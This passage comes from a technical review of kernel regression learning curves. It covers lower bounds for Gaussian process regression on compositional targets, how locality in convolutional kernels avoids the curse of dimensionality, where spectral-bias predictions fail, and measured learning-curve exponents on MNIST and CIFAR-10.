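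Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, calculated the tangent kernel's eigenvalues when both layers are trained. The eigenvalues are zero at odd degrees from 3 upwards, and at the other degrees they fall at the same rate as those of a Laplace kernel on the same sphere. According to *Over-parametrized neural networks as under-determined linear systems* (2020), a kernel on a sphere of two or more dimensions that depends only on the angle between inputs is strictly positive definite exactly when infinitely many even degrees and infinitely many odd degrees have positive weight.

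A target with weight on the missing modes has an error floor, as in the experiments of Jin and colleagues with the function θ², but the learning-curve formulas still apply to the rest of the target. Basri and colleagues restored the odd frequencies by adding bias terms.

### Indefinite kernels

Some similarity functions have negative eigenvalues. *Analysis of Regularized Least Squares in Reproducing Kernel Krein Spaces* (2020) lists the tanh kernel, differences of positive-definite kernels, and the Gaussian kernel with some distances measured along a curved surface.

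For an indefinite kernel, the usual replacement for the RKHS is a Krein space, in which the "squared norm" of a function can be negative. *Fast Learning in Reproducing Kernel Krein Spaces via Signed Measures* (2020) states that such a space exists if and only if the kernel is the difference of two positive-definite kernels, which some indefinite kernels are not. For regularised least squares in these spaces, the *Analysis* derives what it describes as the first learning rates, which equal the RKHS rates in the best case. These results do not extend the teacher-student model to indefinite kernels. A negative eigenvalue cannot be a variance, so an indefinite kernel has no Gaussian process, and therefore no typical target or matched prior.

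### Functions of a sum

The stronger limit comes from fixing the kernel. Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions*, studied targets of the form

f(x) = h(g_1(x_1) + … + g_d(x_d)),

where h and every g_i are functions of one variable, bounded by 1 in size and with slopes of at most 1. Statisticians call these generalised additive models. The learner has n noisy observations spread over the unit cube. To simplify the proofs, Giordano and colleagues replaced the n separate observations with a continuous noisy signal, which is statistically equivalent when n is large.

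They measured error as L2 distance, the square root of the mean squared error, so their exponents are half of β. For the best possible learner, the largest distance over all targets in the class falls as n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors. For the posterior mean of any Gaussian process with mean zero, it falls no faster than

n^(−(2+d)/(4+4d)).

Any kernel is allowed, including one that changes with n. For priors built from wavelets (localised waves at many scales), the limit is n^(−1/(2+d)).

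| Input dimension d | Best possible learner | Limit for any Gaussian process | Limit for wavelet priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

In ten dimensions, β is 0.67 at the best rate, 0.55 at the general limit and 0.17 at the wavelet limit, so halving the mean squared error would take 2.8, 3.6 and 64 times as much data, respectively. The wavelet exponent is also the best possible for an arbitrary function with bounded slope in d dimensions, so in the worst case these priors gain nothing from the additive structure.

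The general limit is much milder, since its exponent never drops below 1/4. Nobody has shown that a Gaussian process attains it, and Giordano and colleagues conjecture that none does. Whether every Gaussian process suffers from the curse of dimensionality on this class is still open.

### Why the kernel cannot adapt

The proof divides the cube into m equal cells. Each candidate target is a small pyramid in one cell and zero elsewhere. A pyramid centred at a is the function max(c − Σ|x_i − a_i|, 0), where c is half the width of a cell, so it has the required form.

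As in the theory for random inputs, a Gaussian process student learns a fraction L_i of each coefficient v_i, which depends on the kernel and n but not on the labels. Here the noise in each coefficient has variance 1/n, so the expected squared error is

Σ [(1 − L_i)² v_i² + L_i²/n].

Suppose there are 100 cells and the pyramid's squared size is 100/n. Take the kernel whose modes are the 100 pyramids, each scaled to mean square 1. The pyramid could be in any cell, so by symmetry every mode should get the same fraction L. The error is then (1 − L)²·100/n + L²·100/n, which is smallest at L = 1/2 and equals 50/n. The pyramid's coefficient is ten times the noise level, so a learner that looks at the data first can keep that coefficient and set the others to zero, which leaves an error of about 1/n.

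Choosing different modes does not help. If each pyramid's squared size is at most m/n, the squared coefficient of any mode, averaged over the m pyramids, is at most 1/n. A mode with a squared coefficient of 1/n adds about as much noise as the error it removes. The student's squared error is therefore at least half of the pyramid's squared size on average. The proof then makes the pyramids as large as the m/n bound allows. Their slope is fixed, so the squared size shrinks as m^(−(2+d)/d). Setting this equal to m/n gives m of order n^(d/(2+2d)) and a squared error of order n^(−(2+d)/(2+2d)), whose square root is the stated limit.

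The limit is tighter for wavelet priors because, for each n, a single target is hard for all of them. Giordano and colleagues choose a function of x_1 + … + x_d whose squared coefficients are at least 1/n on about n^(d/(2+d)) wavelets. Each of these wavelets adds about 1/n to the student's error, whatever learned fractions the student uses.

### How much the bound means

The result concerns the largest error over the class, which Giordano and colleagues need in order to exclude trivial cases such as a prior centred on the true target. The proof bounds an average over the m pyramids, so it also applies to a typical target from a teacher that places a single pyramid in a random cell. This does not contradict the optimality of the matched student, because that teacher is not a Gaussian process. A Gaussian teacher with the same average squared coefficients would put a small random multiple of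 the pyramid in every cell, and a linear student is optimal for that teacher.

The practical size of the effect is less certain. The stated bound on the posterior mean applies only when n ≥ 2(d+2)!, about 960 million examples for d = 10, and its constant is tiny. The bound establishes a gap in the exponent but does not give a useful estimate of the error at ordinary sample sizes.

*A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices* (2025) studies smaller n, of order d^q, for kernels that depend on the inner product of two inputs. The targets are sums of a few functions that each vary along one fixed direction. Kernel ridge regression cannot learn the parts of these targets with polynomial degree above 4q/3. With d = 100 and about 10,000 examples, it learns nothing above degree 2, even if the target depends on only one direction.

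The Giordano bound also implies that an uncertainty region meant to contain the target with high probability is either much larger than necessary or likely to miss it. The bound does not cover methods that first learn a low-dimensional representation of the inputs and then apply a Gaussian process to it.

### Linear estimators and uneven functions

Statisticians have known since the 1990s that methods linear in the labels are suboptimal for some classes of functions. The classic examples are functions with jumps and functions that are smooth except for a few spikes. *Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning* (2018) studies such functions in Besov spaces, whose measure of smoothness tolerates isolated spikes. Linear estimators, including kernel ridge regression, miss the best possible convergence rate there, while a deep network reaches it up to a factor of log² n. *Estimation error analysis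 of deep learning on the regression problem* (2020) explains that a linear method has fixed basis functions, so it cannot use finer resolution just where the spikes are.

*On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning* (2019) explains these failures geometrically. For a linear method, the noise contributes the same error whatever the target, and the bias is linear in the target. The squared bias for an average of several targets is therefore no larger than the largest squared bias among them. So the method's worst error over a class of functions equals its worst error over the convex hull, the set of all averages of functions in the class. For single pyramids, the hull includes functions with small pyramids in every cell, which are hard to learn.

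Those older results did not cover generalised additive models, so Giordano and colleagues needed a new argument. Their rates are close to those in *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness* (2019), which considers targets that depend on one unknown linear combination of the inputs. As d grows, the squared error rate of the best linear method approaches n^(−1/2), which corresponds to a distance of n^(−1/4), as in the Giordano bound. The rate for deep networks does not depend on d.

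A well-tuned fixed kernel can reach the best possible convergence rate for targets of matching smoothness. According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), learning features can help when the kernel's fixed modes align poorly with the target.

### Deep Gaussian processes

A Bayesian can avoid the bound by using a non-Gaussian prior. One such prior is a deep Gaussian process, which is a composition of Gaussian process draws, such as g(h(x)) with g and h both random. The composition is not Gaussian, so the posterior mean is not linear in the labels.

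*Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors* (Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber, 2022) constructs a deep Gaussian process prior whose posterior contracts at the best possible rate, up to factors of log n. Sampling from the prior starts with a structure, which specifies how many functions to compose, which variables each one uses and how smooth each one is. Each function in that structure is then drawn from a Gaussian process. Composing random functions makes the result rougher, so the prior is restricted to draws that stay close to a bounded set of smooth functions. Large structures could overfit, so the prior gives them very low probability.

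These safeguards work in the limit of large n but are not practical. For an additive model in ten variables, for example, the prior probability of the correct structure includes a factor of exp(−exp(exp(22))). Composing Gaussian processes without them is not flexible enough to adapt to every structure and smoothness, according to *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024). *Deep Horseshoe Gaussian Processes* (2024) analyses a later construction for compositional targets, mainly with a posterior that gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does.

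Deep Gaussian processes also have an advantage over a single Gaussian process when the data depend on the target only indirectly, through a nonlinear equation. In this setting the posterior is no longer Gaussian and the general argument for the lower bound fails, so *Deep Gaussian Process Priors for Bayesian Inference in Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2023) proves the bound only for specific Gaussian priors.

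### Building locality into the kernel

The outer function h causes the difficulty. Without it, the target is a sum of one-variable functions. If these are independent Gaussian process draws, their sum is also a Gaussian process draw, whose kernel is the sum of their kernels. A student can use that kernel, so a fixed kernel can exploit additive structure that its designer knows about.

Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, calculated how much this gains. Their inputs are sequences of d numbers, and the target is a sum of random functions that each depend on a patch of t adjacent numbers. A "local" teacher draws a separate function for each patch. A "convolutional" teacher uses the same function for every patch, so shifting the input leaves the target unchanged. The student has a kernel of either type,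 with patches of size s. If C is an ordinary kernel on patches and |P| is the number of patches, the two kernels are

K_local(x, x') = (1/|P|) Σ_i C(x_i, x'_i) and K_conv(x, x') = (1/|P|²) Σ_{i,j} C(x_i, x'_j),

where x_i is now the i-th patch of x. The tangent kernels of one-hidden-layer networks with local or convolutional connections have this form, with s as the filter size.

Let α_T and α_S be the decay powers of the teacher's and student's patch kernels. For a student without a ridge,

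β = (α_T − t)/s,

provided that the student's patches contain the teacher's and that α_T − t is at most 2α_S. The input dimension d does not appear. If the student's patch is the whole input and t = d, this is the grid formula from earlier.

The derivation counts modes. The student's modes are waves on patches, and about k^s of them have frequency below k, times a constant for the number of patches. With n examples the student learns frequencies up to about n^(1/s). The teacher's power above that frequency lies on t-dimensional waves and adds up to

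∫ k^(t−1) k^(−α_T) dk, from n^(1/s) upwards, which is of order n^(−(α_T − t)/s).

For a Laplace teacher, α_T = t + 1, so the teacher's patch size t cancels and β = 1/s. A student whose patches are too large therefore has a smaller β, set by its own patch size s. Here are the predictions for Laplace patch kernels with d = 9 and t = 3.

| Student's patch size s | β | Data needed to halve the error |
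|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 8 times as much |
| 5 | 1/5 | 32 times as much |
| 7 | 1/7 | 128 times as much |
| 9 (whole input) | 1/9 | 512 times as much |

Shift invariance matters much less than locality. A local student learning a convolutional target has to learn the same function separately at each of the |P| positions, so it needs |P| times as many examples as a convolutional student. The exponent of the learning curve stays the same.

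Favero and colleagues tested the formula with 128 to 8,192 training points drawn uniformly from a cube, averaging over 128 teachers. With s = t = 3, the learning curves for d = 9, 12 and 15 all had an exponent of 1/3. When they divided n by the number of patches, the local students' curves matched the convolutional ones. Students with patches smaller than the teacher's stopped improving, as did convolutional students learning a target that was not shift-invariant. The predicted exponents appeared with only a few hundred examples.

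Favero and colleagues repeated the test with inputs on a sphere and with the actual tangent kernels of convolutional networks, including kernels computed from randomly initialised networks about a million units wide. The exponents stayed the same, although these cases violate assumptions of the derivation. On pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, smaller patches gave faster decay. (One sentence in the supplement states the reverse, evidently a slip, since it also concludes that locality is key.)

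The ridgeless formula relies on the approximate theory for random inputs. Favero and colleagues proved a version with a ridge, assuming that the mode values behave like Gaussian variables. If the ridge penalty added to the average squared error shrinks as n^(−γ), with γ below 1/2, then β = γ(α_T − t)/α_S. For Laplace kernels with s = t = 3, β is less than 1/8, well below the ridgeless 1/3, but it also does not depend on d.

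### Deep convolutional kernels

A student with one patch size can only learn sums of functions of patches of that size. Deep convolutional networks combine neighbouring patches layer by layer, so they can represent functions of the whole input. Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2022) asked in *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?* whether infinitely wide networks of this type still benefit from locality.

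If each small patch of the input is normalised to length 1, a patch of two numbers reduces to one angle, and the effective dimension of a group of patches is its number of angles. Each hidden layer of a convolutional network contributes a set of modes that depend on the group of inputs its units connect to. For a group with D_l dimensions, the eigenvalues at frequency k fall as k^(−2ν − D_l), where ν = 1/2 for the tangent kernel. At the same frequency, a mode that depends on a few adjacent patches therefore has a much larger eigenvalue than one that depends on the whole input, and the student learns it earlier. This advantage requires the relevant patches to be adjacent. In a fully connected network, all modes of the same frequency have equal eigenvalues.

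Suppose that the target depends on one group with D_l dimensions, that the whole input has D, and that the target's squared coefficients fall as k^(−2m − D_l). For a ridgeless student, Cagnetta and colleagues derive

β = [2m/(2ν + D_l)] × [1 + 2ν/D].

For 16 input numbers, D is 8. The next table applies the formula to a target as rough as a Laplace draw (2m = 1), with two other students for comparison.

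| Target depends on | D_l | Deep convolutional kernel | Local kernel with the right patch size | Fully connected kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 adjacent inputs | 2 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 8 adjacent inputs | 4 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| All 16 inputs | 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The deep kernel does slightly worse than a kernel designed for the correct patch size, but its designer does not need to know that size. As D grows, the deep kernel's exponents in the first two rows tend to 1/3 and 1/5, while the fully connected kernel's exponent tends to zero. Cagnetta and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the error with an optimal ridge, and for local targets the exponent in that bound does not tend to zero as D grows either.

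Simulations with Gaussian process teachers of different depths agreed with the ridgeless formula. A student of depth four avoided the curse of dimensionality on targets from teachers of depth two and three, but not on targets from a teacher of depth four, which depend on the whole input. The theory requires non-overlapping patches and leaves out pooling, the averaging step in most image networks. A small convolutional network reached 53% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with these restrictions and 62% without them.

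A randomly initialised, infinitely wide convolutional network is a draw from a Gaussian process, so no learner beats the matched kernel student on average. In the same paper, this student has β = 3/D when the network is deep and its output depends on the whole input, which gives 0.03 for D = 100. A hierarchical architecture therefore does not make its random functions efficiently learnable. Cagnetta and colleagues conclude that such functions are poor models of real data, which networks do learn efficiently.

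Cagnetta and colleagues suggest a much smaller family of targets instead, such as g(h_1(x_1), h_2(x_2)), where x_1 and x_2 are two halves of the input and g, h_1 and h_2 return single numbers. Statistical theory shows that some learners need few examples for these targets, but it does not guarantee that gradient descent can learn them as efficiently. In preliminary experiments with random Gaussian g and h, convolutional networks in the kernel regime did not appear to learn them efficiently, as expected from the Giordano bound. They left open whether networks that learn their own features do better.

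## Solvable cases in which the predictions fail

The eigenvalue formula for random inputs assumes that mode values behave like independent Gaussian variables and that the result is self-averaging. Real inputs satisfy neither assumption exactly, yet the formula often works. Finding where it fails requires a problem whose predicted and true errors can both be calculated. Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart (2022) constructed such a problem in *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, and the formula gives the wrong exponent β for it in low dimension.

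The task is binary classification without label noise. The target is +1 where the first coordinate x_1 is positive and −1 where it is negative, and the student has a Laplace kernel. The density of x_1 is proportional to |x_1|^χ exp(−x_1²), and the other coordinates are distributed uniformly on a sphere, so that the data have d dimensions in total. When χ = 0, the class boundary at x_1 = 0 lies in a well-populated region. When χ > 0, the density vanishes at the boundary, and fewer points lie near it as χ grows. This sparse region imitates real data such as the MNIST digits, for which two-dimensional maps show few images between the classes.

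### Two points fix the error

In one dimension, let x_A and x_B be the training inputs nearest the boundary on its negative and positive sides. A ridgeless Laplace student on a line nearly joins neighbouring labels with straight lines. Away from the boundary, neighbouring labels are equal and the prediction is almost exact. Between x_A and x_B the prediction climbs steadily from −1 to +1, while the target jumps at zero, so the squared error there is of order 1. The test error is then proportional to the chance that a test input falls between x_A and x_B. (The regions beyond the outermost training inputs add at most a term of the same order.)

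This chance is about 1/n on each side, because x_A and x_B are the closest of the n training points to the boundary. So β = 1 for every χ. The width of the gap, however, depends on χ. The probability within distance r of the boundary grows as r^(1+χ), so the gap is of order n^(−1/(1+χ)). With 10,000 training inputs, x_B typically lies about 0.0002 from the boundary for χ = 0 and about 0.014 for χ = 1.

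An error that depends on only two training points does not self-average. The probability in the gap between them has mean 2/n and standard deviation √2/n, so it varies between training sets by about 70% of its mean, whether n is a hundred or a million. When the target is drawn from a Laplace process, the student makes a small error in each of the n gaps, and the fluctuations average out.

### What the formula predicts

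To apply the eigenvalue formula, Tomasini and colleagues had to find the kernel's modes for an uneven density, which is rarely possible. They differentiated the equation that defines the modes twice and obtained

φ_i''(x) = [1/ℓ² − 2p(x)/(λ_i ℓ)] φ_i(x),

where p is the input density and ℓ the kernel's length scale. This has the same form as the Schrödinger equation for a particle in a potential, so they could use approximations from quantum mechanics. A mode oscillates quickly where the data are dense and slowly where they are sparse. Near the boundary it barely oscillates within a distance of order λ_i^(1/(2+χ)).

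The eigenvalues fall as i^(−2) for every χ. According to the formula, a student with n examples learns about n modes, so it should be able to locate the jump to within n^(−2/(2+χ)). For χ = 1 and n = 10,000 that is about 0.002, but the gap containing no training inputs is several times wider, so the data don't determine the boundary as precisely as the formula predicts.

The probability within the predicted width gives the predicted exponent, β = 2(1+χ)/(2+χ), which is 4/3 for χ = 1, while the true value is 1. The mistake does not come from a wrong decay rate for the target's coefficients. Tomasini and colleagues calculated the coefficients numerically for χ = 2 and found that v_i² falls as i^(−2.5), as their theory predicts. The formula would reproduce the true error only if v_i² fell as i^(−2).

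They also studied targets that diverge at the boundary, sign(x)|x|^(−ξ), for which the true exponent is 1 − 2ξ/(1+χ). The formula predicts a larger exponent whenever χ > 0. For example, it gives 1/2 instead of 1/3 when χ = 2 and ξ = 1. In simulations with up to 10,000 training inputs, the fitted exponents agreed with the true values.

### Higher dimensions and uneven density

For d > 1, Tomasini and colleagues replaced the proof with a scaling argument. A ball of radius r centred on the boundary contains about n r^(d+χ) training inputs, so the typical spacing there is n^(−1/(d+χ)). The student's prediction is unreliable within that distance of the boundary, and the probability of landing there gives

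β = (1+χ)/(d+χ).

The eigenvalue formula gives

β = (1 + 1/d)(1+χ)/(1+d+χ).

Both equal 1/d when χ = 0. They differ when χ = 1, but the difference shrinks quickly as d grows.

| d | β with χ = 0 | True β with χ = 1 | Formula's β with χ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.343 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.183 |

The assumption that inputs spread regularly over their space combines two conditions: a grid, which excludes accidental gaps and clusters, and an even density. The even density matters more. For this task, replacing the grid with random inputs leaves the exponent at 1/d as long as the density at the boundary is not zero, whereas emptying the boundary region raises the exponent in ten dimensions from 0.1 to 0.18. A theorem for uniform inputs cannot predict that increase, but the eigenvalue formula, which accounts for the density through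 the modes, predicts it to within 1%.

The failure also requires the target to change exactly where the data are sparse. If the target were instead a draw from a Laplace process on a line, with the same uneven data density, the student's error in each gap would be roughly the gap's probability, about 1/n, times its length. The wide gap at zero would then contribute a vanishing share of the total error, and both the true exponent and the formula's would be 1. Typical draws from a Gaussian process do not change specifically where the data are sparse, but class labels may well do so, since class boundaries naturally run between clusters.

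### How a ridge restores the formula

A ridge makes the student's prediction smoother, so that it crosses from −1 to +1 over some width w even when training inputs lie closer to the boundary. In one dimension, a balance between two costs sets this width. The Laplace kernel's norm penalises steep slopes, and a crossing of width w costs about (σ²/n)ℓ/w. Missing the labels inside the crossing costs about w^(1+χ), the share of inputs there. The two are equal when

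w ≈ (σ²ℓ/n)^(1/(2+χ)).

If w is much wider than the gap around the boundary, many training inputs determine the crossing together and the prediction self-averages. If w is narrower than the gap, the two nearest points decide, as they do without a ridge. The changeover comes when w equals the gap. In d dimensions the corresponding argument puts it at a ridge of order

σ² ≈ n^(−1/(d+χ)).

For d = 1, χ = 1 and ℓ = 1, with 10,000 training inputs, the crossover ridge is about 0.01, up to constants. A ridge of 1 gives a crossing width of about 0.05, with around ten training inputs on each side of the boundary. Since the crossover ridge shrinks as n grows, any student with a fixed ridge eventually enters the regime where the formula works.

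Tomasini and colleagues simulated this case, averaging the error over 200 training sets. The measured error matched the formula at large ridges, but at small ridges the two levelled off at different values. When they divided each ridge by the predicted crossover, n^(−1/2), the curves for different n coincided. A similar test with d = 2 and χ = 1 also gave a single curve.

They also measured self-averaging directly by training two students on different training sets of the same size and comparing the predictions at test points to which the students assigned opposite signs. Below the crossover, the mean squared difference between their predictions did not shrink as n grew. The method of Jacot and colleagues for estimating the test error from the training data alone failed at the same ridge, so a practitioner could not have relied on it to detect the problem.

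In more than one dimension, the boundary passes through many separate gaps, and the average test error can be stable even though individual predictions near the boundary are not. The learning curve can therefore look smooth even when the predictions fail to self-average.

### The check on CIFAR-10

Tomasini and colleagues repeated the ridge experiment on CIFAR-10, with its ten classes merged into two. With d = 35, an earlier estimate of the dataset's effective dimension, and χ = 1.5, the model described well how the test error depended on the ridge. Below a certain ridge, students trained on different images disagreed strongly near the class boundary at every n, and above it the disagreement fell rapidly. The curves for different n nearly coincided when the ridge was divided by its predicted crossover value. The behaviour was similar on MNIST, with d = 15 and χ = 6.

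The curves coincide, which supports the model's general picture more than its value of χ. With d = 35, a hundredfold increase in n lowers the predicted crossover ridge by only 12%, and it would do the same if χ were zero. The size of the error is more informative about χ, since over the same range the ridgeless error should fall by a factor of 1.37 for χ = 1.5 and 1.14 for χ = 0. One detail that did not fit was the disagreement between students at small ridges, which halved as n grew a hundredfold, although the model predicts a constant value. Tomasini and colleagues suspect that the real class boundaries have a more complex geometry than a flat surface with uniform density along it.

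If the model is roughly right, it explains how the formula can succeed on images even though its assumptions fail there. For d = 35 and χ = 1.5, the true exponent is 0.0685 and the formula gives 0.0686, a difference too small for any experiment to detect.

### Right exponent, wrong constant

Even with χ = 0, the simulated error on a line departs from the formula when the ridge is below its crossover value. The formula still gives the correct exponent, but the constant in front is wrong. One can calculate the constant at large n for a ridgeless Laplace student with uniform random inputs on a circle of circumference 1.

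| Target | True average error | Eigenvalue formula |
|---|---|---|
| +1 on one half of the circle, −1 on the other | 8/(3n) | 2/n |
| Draw from a matched Laplace process | 2/(3nℓ) | 1/(2nℓ) |

In both cases the true error is a third larger than predicted. For the Laplace draw the error does self-average, so the discrepancy must come from treating the mode values as Gaussian. The student's error depends on the squares of the gaps between neighbouring inputs, and the Gaussian substitute does not reproduce how much these gaps vary.

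Tomasini and colleagues show that the modes can be far from Gaussian when the density is uneven. As x approaches a boundary where the density falls to zero, every mode grows as |x|^(−χ/4) until x is within some distance of the boundary, which depends on the mode. The distribution of a mode's values therefore has a power-law tail with exponent −(5 + 4/χ). The modes are also far from independent, because many of them are large at the same inputs near the boundary.

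The prediction can still hold for structured, non-Gaussian inputs when they have more components. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) gave a kernel student inputs that are themselves small datasets. Each input contained seven pairs (x, y) that followed one of 16 linear rules, with some noise, and a new x whose y the student had to predict. Each x had five components, so each input had 47 numbers. The formula agreed closely with the measured error for up to 50,000 training examples.

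### Gaussian features in high dimension

The failures above disappear in high dimension, but a different one appears there when the loss is not the squared error. It occurs in random-feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay at their random initial values while training fits only the output weights. With infinitely many hidden units and a squared loss, such a model becomes a kernel student. Theorists often analyse these models by replacing the hidden units' outputs and the signal behind the labels with jointly Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances. Earlier proofs justify this replacement for many losses when the number of examples and the number of hidden units both grow in proportion to d.

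Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* that the substitute can fail once both numbers grow as d². They compared two degree-3 polynomial targets with Gaussian inputs. One depends on a single direction u of the input. The other has the same total weight at each degree, but spreads it randomly over all the polynomials of that degree. Both targets have the same Gaussian substitute and so the same predicted error.

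In simulations with d = 50 and 1,250 examples, the prediction was right for the random polynomial under every loss tested. For the single-direction target, it was right only when the squared error was used for both training and testing. It failed when the model was trained with the hinge loss, a standard classification loss, and when the model was trained with the squared error but tested by counting misclassified points.

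A smaller example shows why. Let G = u·x, a standard Gaussian variable, and let the target be (G² − 1)/√2. A student that can fit all quadratic polynomials predicts a multiple of this target plus an approximately Gaussian error. The prediction's distribution is lopsided because G² − 1 never falls below −1 but can be very large. If the student has learned the target well, its prediction is positive for about 32% of inputs, whereas a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance is positive 50% of the time. A random quadratic target is a sum of many small terms, so its distribution is close to Gaussian and the Gaussian substitute remains accurate.

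The substitute has the correct means and covariances, which determine the squared test error, but the share of misclassified inputs depends on the whole distribution. The eigenvalue formula predicts the squared error of a student trained on the squared error, so this failure does not affect it. With a large enough ridge, the eigenvalue conditions of Zhou and colleagues also guarantee that the error has the order the formula predicts, so non-Gaussian modes could change the constant but not the exponent.

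### Repairing the substitute

Wen and colleagues correct the substitute with a conditional Gaussian model, which keeps the terms along the special direction, G and G² − 1, unchanged and replaces only the remaining parts of the features with Gaussian variables. If the target depends on s directions, the model needs s(s+1)/2 non-Gaussian quadratic terms, a number that does not grow with d. The rest is Gaussian, so the usual tools still give explicit equations for the error.

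They prove that the training and test errors of the random-feature model approach those of the conditional model when the numbers of examples and hidden units grow as d². The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a polynomial activation function and a ridge that shrinks at most very slowly, which excludes ridgeless students. It also requires losses whose slope stays bounded, though they say minor changes to the proof would cover the squared error. If the number of examples grows as a higher power of d, the conditional model must also keep polynomials of higher degree.

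The correction matters for classification. When the labels depend on a quadratic function of the input's component along one direction, the true class boundary can consist of two parallel planes, and the conditional model describes how well the student recovers them. It also predicts how many hidden units the student needs to fit all the training labels. In experiments with d = 50 and 1,125 examples, the measured number closely matched the conditional model's prediction, while the Gaussian substitute predicted the wrong number.

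### Where the Gaussian substitute holds

The squared error also has a special role outside random features. In *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) studied linear students with many types of non-Gaussian input, when n is proportional to the number of input components. They separated two properties that earlier work often treated together: whether the student's predictions on new inputs are Gaussian, and whether Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance would give the same error.

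Their theory approximates a prediction as the sum of a Gaussian term, which comes from the randomness of the training set, and an independent term μ·x, where μ is the student's weight vector averaged over training sets. The prediction is Gaussian exactly when μ·x is. If x has many independent components and μ spreads its weight over all of them, the central limit theorem makes μ·x nearly Gaussian. If μ concentrates on a few components, or on a direction that separates clusters in the data, μ·x can remain non-Gaussian. This account rests partly on a conjecture that extends a theorem for Gaussian inputs, though simulations with several losses support it.

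In one experiment, a student learned a noisy linear target from 50 examples, whose inputs had 30 independent components, each with a two-peaked distribution. Yaakoubi and colleagues gradually changed the training loss from the squared error to the absolute error. With the squared error, Gaussian inputs gave the same test error, even though the student's predictions were visibly non-Gaussian. Once the loss included any absolute error, Gaussian inputs gave the wrong test error.

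Training with the squared error does not by itself ensure that a Gaussian model predicts the classification error correctly. Wen and colleagues cite a result for data made of several clusters, in which squared-error training yields nearly the same classifier on the real data as on a matching mixture of Gaussians, but the classifier's error rate differs between the two kinds of data. Similarly, if a kernel student learns labels of +1 and −1 by regression, an accurate prediction of its squared error may not give the share of inputs that it misclassifies.

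## Predicting learning curves on image datasets

An image dataset has labels but no known teacher. To apply the eigenvalue formula, researchers must measure the student's eigenvalues λ_i under the distribution of images and the coefficients v_i of the labels in the student's modes, both of which a theorist would normally choose. They have done this for simple image tasks, first to predict only the exponent β and later to predict whole learning curves.

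### Measured exponents on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Spigler and colleagues turned MNIST and CIFAR-10 into two-class problems with labels +1 and −1. They split MNIST into odd and even digits, and CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes. They used Laplace and Gaussian kernels with a length scale of 1,000, each in both ridgeless regression and a support vector machine, which is a kernel classifier. They measured squared error for regression and the share of misclassified test images for the support vector machine. They then fitted a power law to the averaged curves over the last tenfold increase in n.

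The exponent β was about 0.4 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and was nearly the same for both kernels and both ways of training. On MNIST, Laplace kernels with length scales from 10 to 10,000 also had the same exponent, although the error was higher by a constant factor at a length scale of 10. One would expect this from the grid theorem, in which β depends on the student only if its kernel is much too rough.

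The classical guarantees do not explain the measured exponents. The guarantee for Lipschitz targets, β = 1/d, gives about 0.001 for MNIST (784 pixels) and 0.0003 for CIFAR-10 (3,072 pixel values). The RKHS guarantee of 1/2 is higher than either measurement.

### Predicting the exponent from the labels

Spigler and colleagues then tried to derive the exponents from the student's modes. They took a large pool of N labelled images and calculated the N-by-N kernel matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix approximate the modes at those images, a procedure known as kernel principal component analysis. The scalar product of the i-th eigenvector with the column of labels estimates v_i, up to a constant factor. If a student with n examples learns about the first n modes and misses the rest, its error should be proportional to

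Σ v_i², summed from i = n to N.

They plotted this sum against n and fitted its slope. If v_i² falls as i^(−a), the slope gives β = a − 1.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted a | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Predicted β | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Measured β | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Data needed to halve the error, from the predicted β | 7 times as much | 20,000 times as much |
| Data needed to halve the error, from the measured β | 6 times as much | 1,000 times as much |

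Computing the sum requires no training and no test set, so the agreement supports the claim that the student learns about n modes from n examples. It also shows that the target need not be drawn from a Gaussian process, since binary labels are not, and the prediction uses only how fast their coefficients decay.

The CIFAR-10 result is much weaker evidence than the MNIST one. Over a tenfold increase in n, the error falls by 15% if β = 0.07 and by 21% if β = 0.1, so a small mistake in fitting β can cause a 20-fold change in the amount of data predicted to halve the error. A fit over one decade also cannot establish that the curve is a power law. Between 3,000 and 30,000 examples, an error proportional to 1/log n stays within 1% of a power law with β = 0.11, but it eventually falls more slowly than any power of n. On MNIST the error falls by more than half per decade, so the two kinds of curve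 are easier to tell apart.

The comparison also tests only the slope of the curves, because Spigler and colleagues shifted them vertically. The sum must reach zero at n = N even if the real error does not, so only values of n far below N are informative. Spigler and colleagues repeated the calculation with larger and larger pools to check that the slope settled.

### The smoothness paradox

If we treat the labels as a draw from a Matérn teacher, the grid formula β = 2ν/d implies that a learning-curve exponent β corresponds to a target with ν = βd/2 derivatives. This number is implausibly large when d is the number of pixel values.

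| Dataset | Pixel values | Implied derivatives | Effective dimension | Implied derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 157 | 15 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 154 | 35 | 1.75 |

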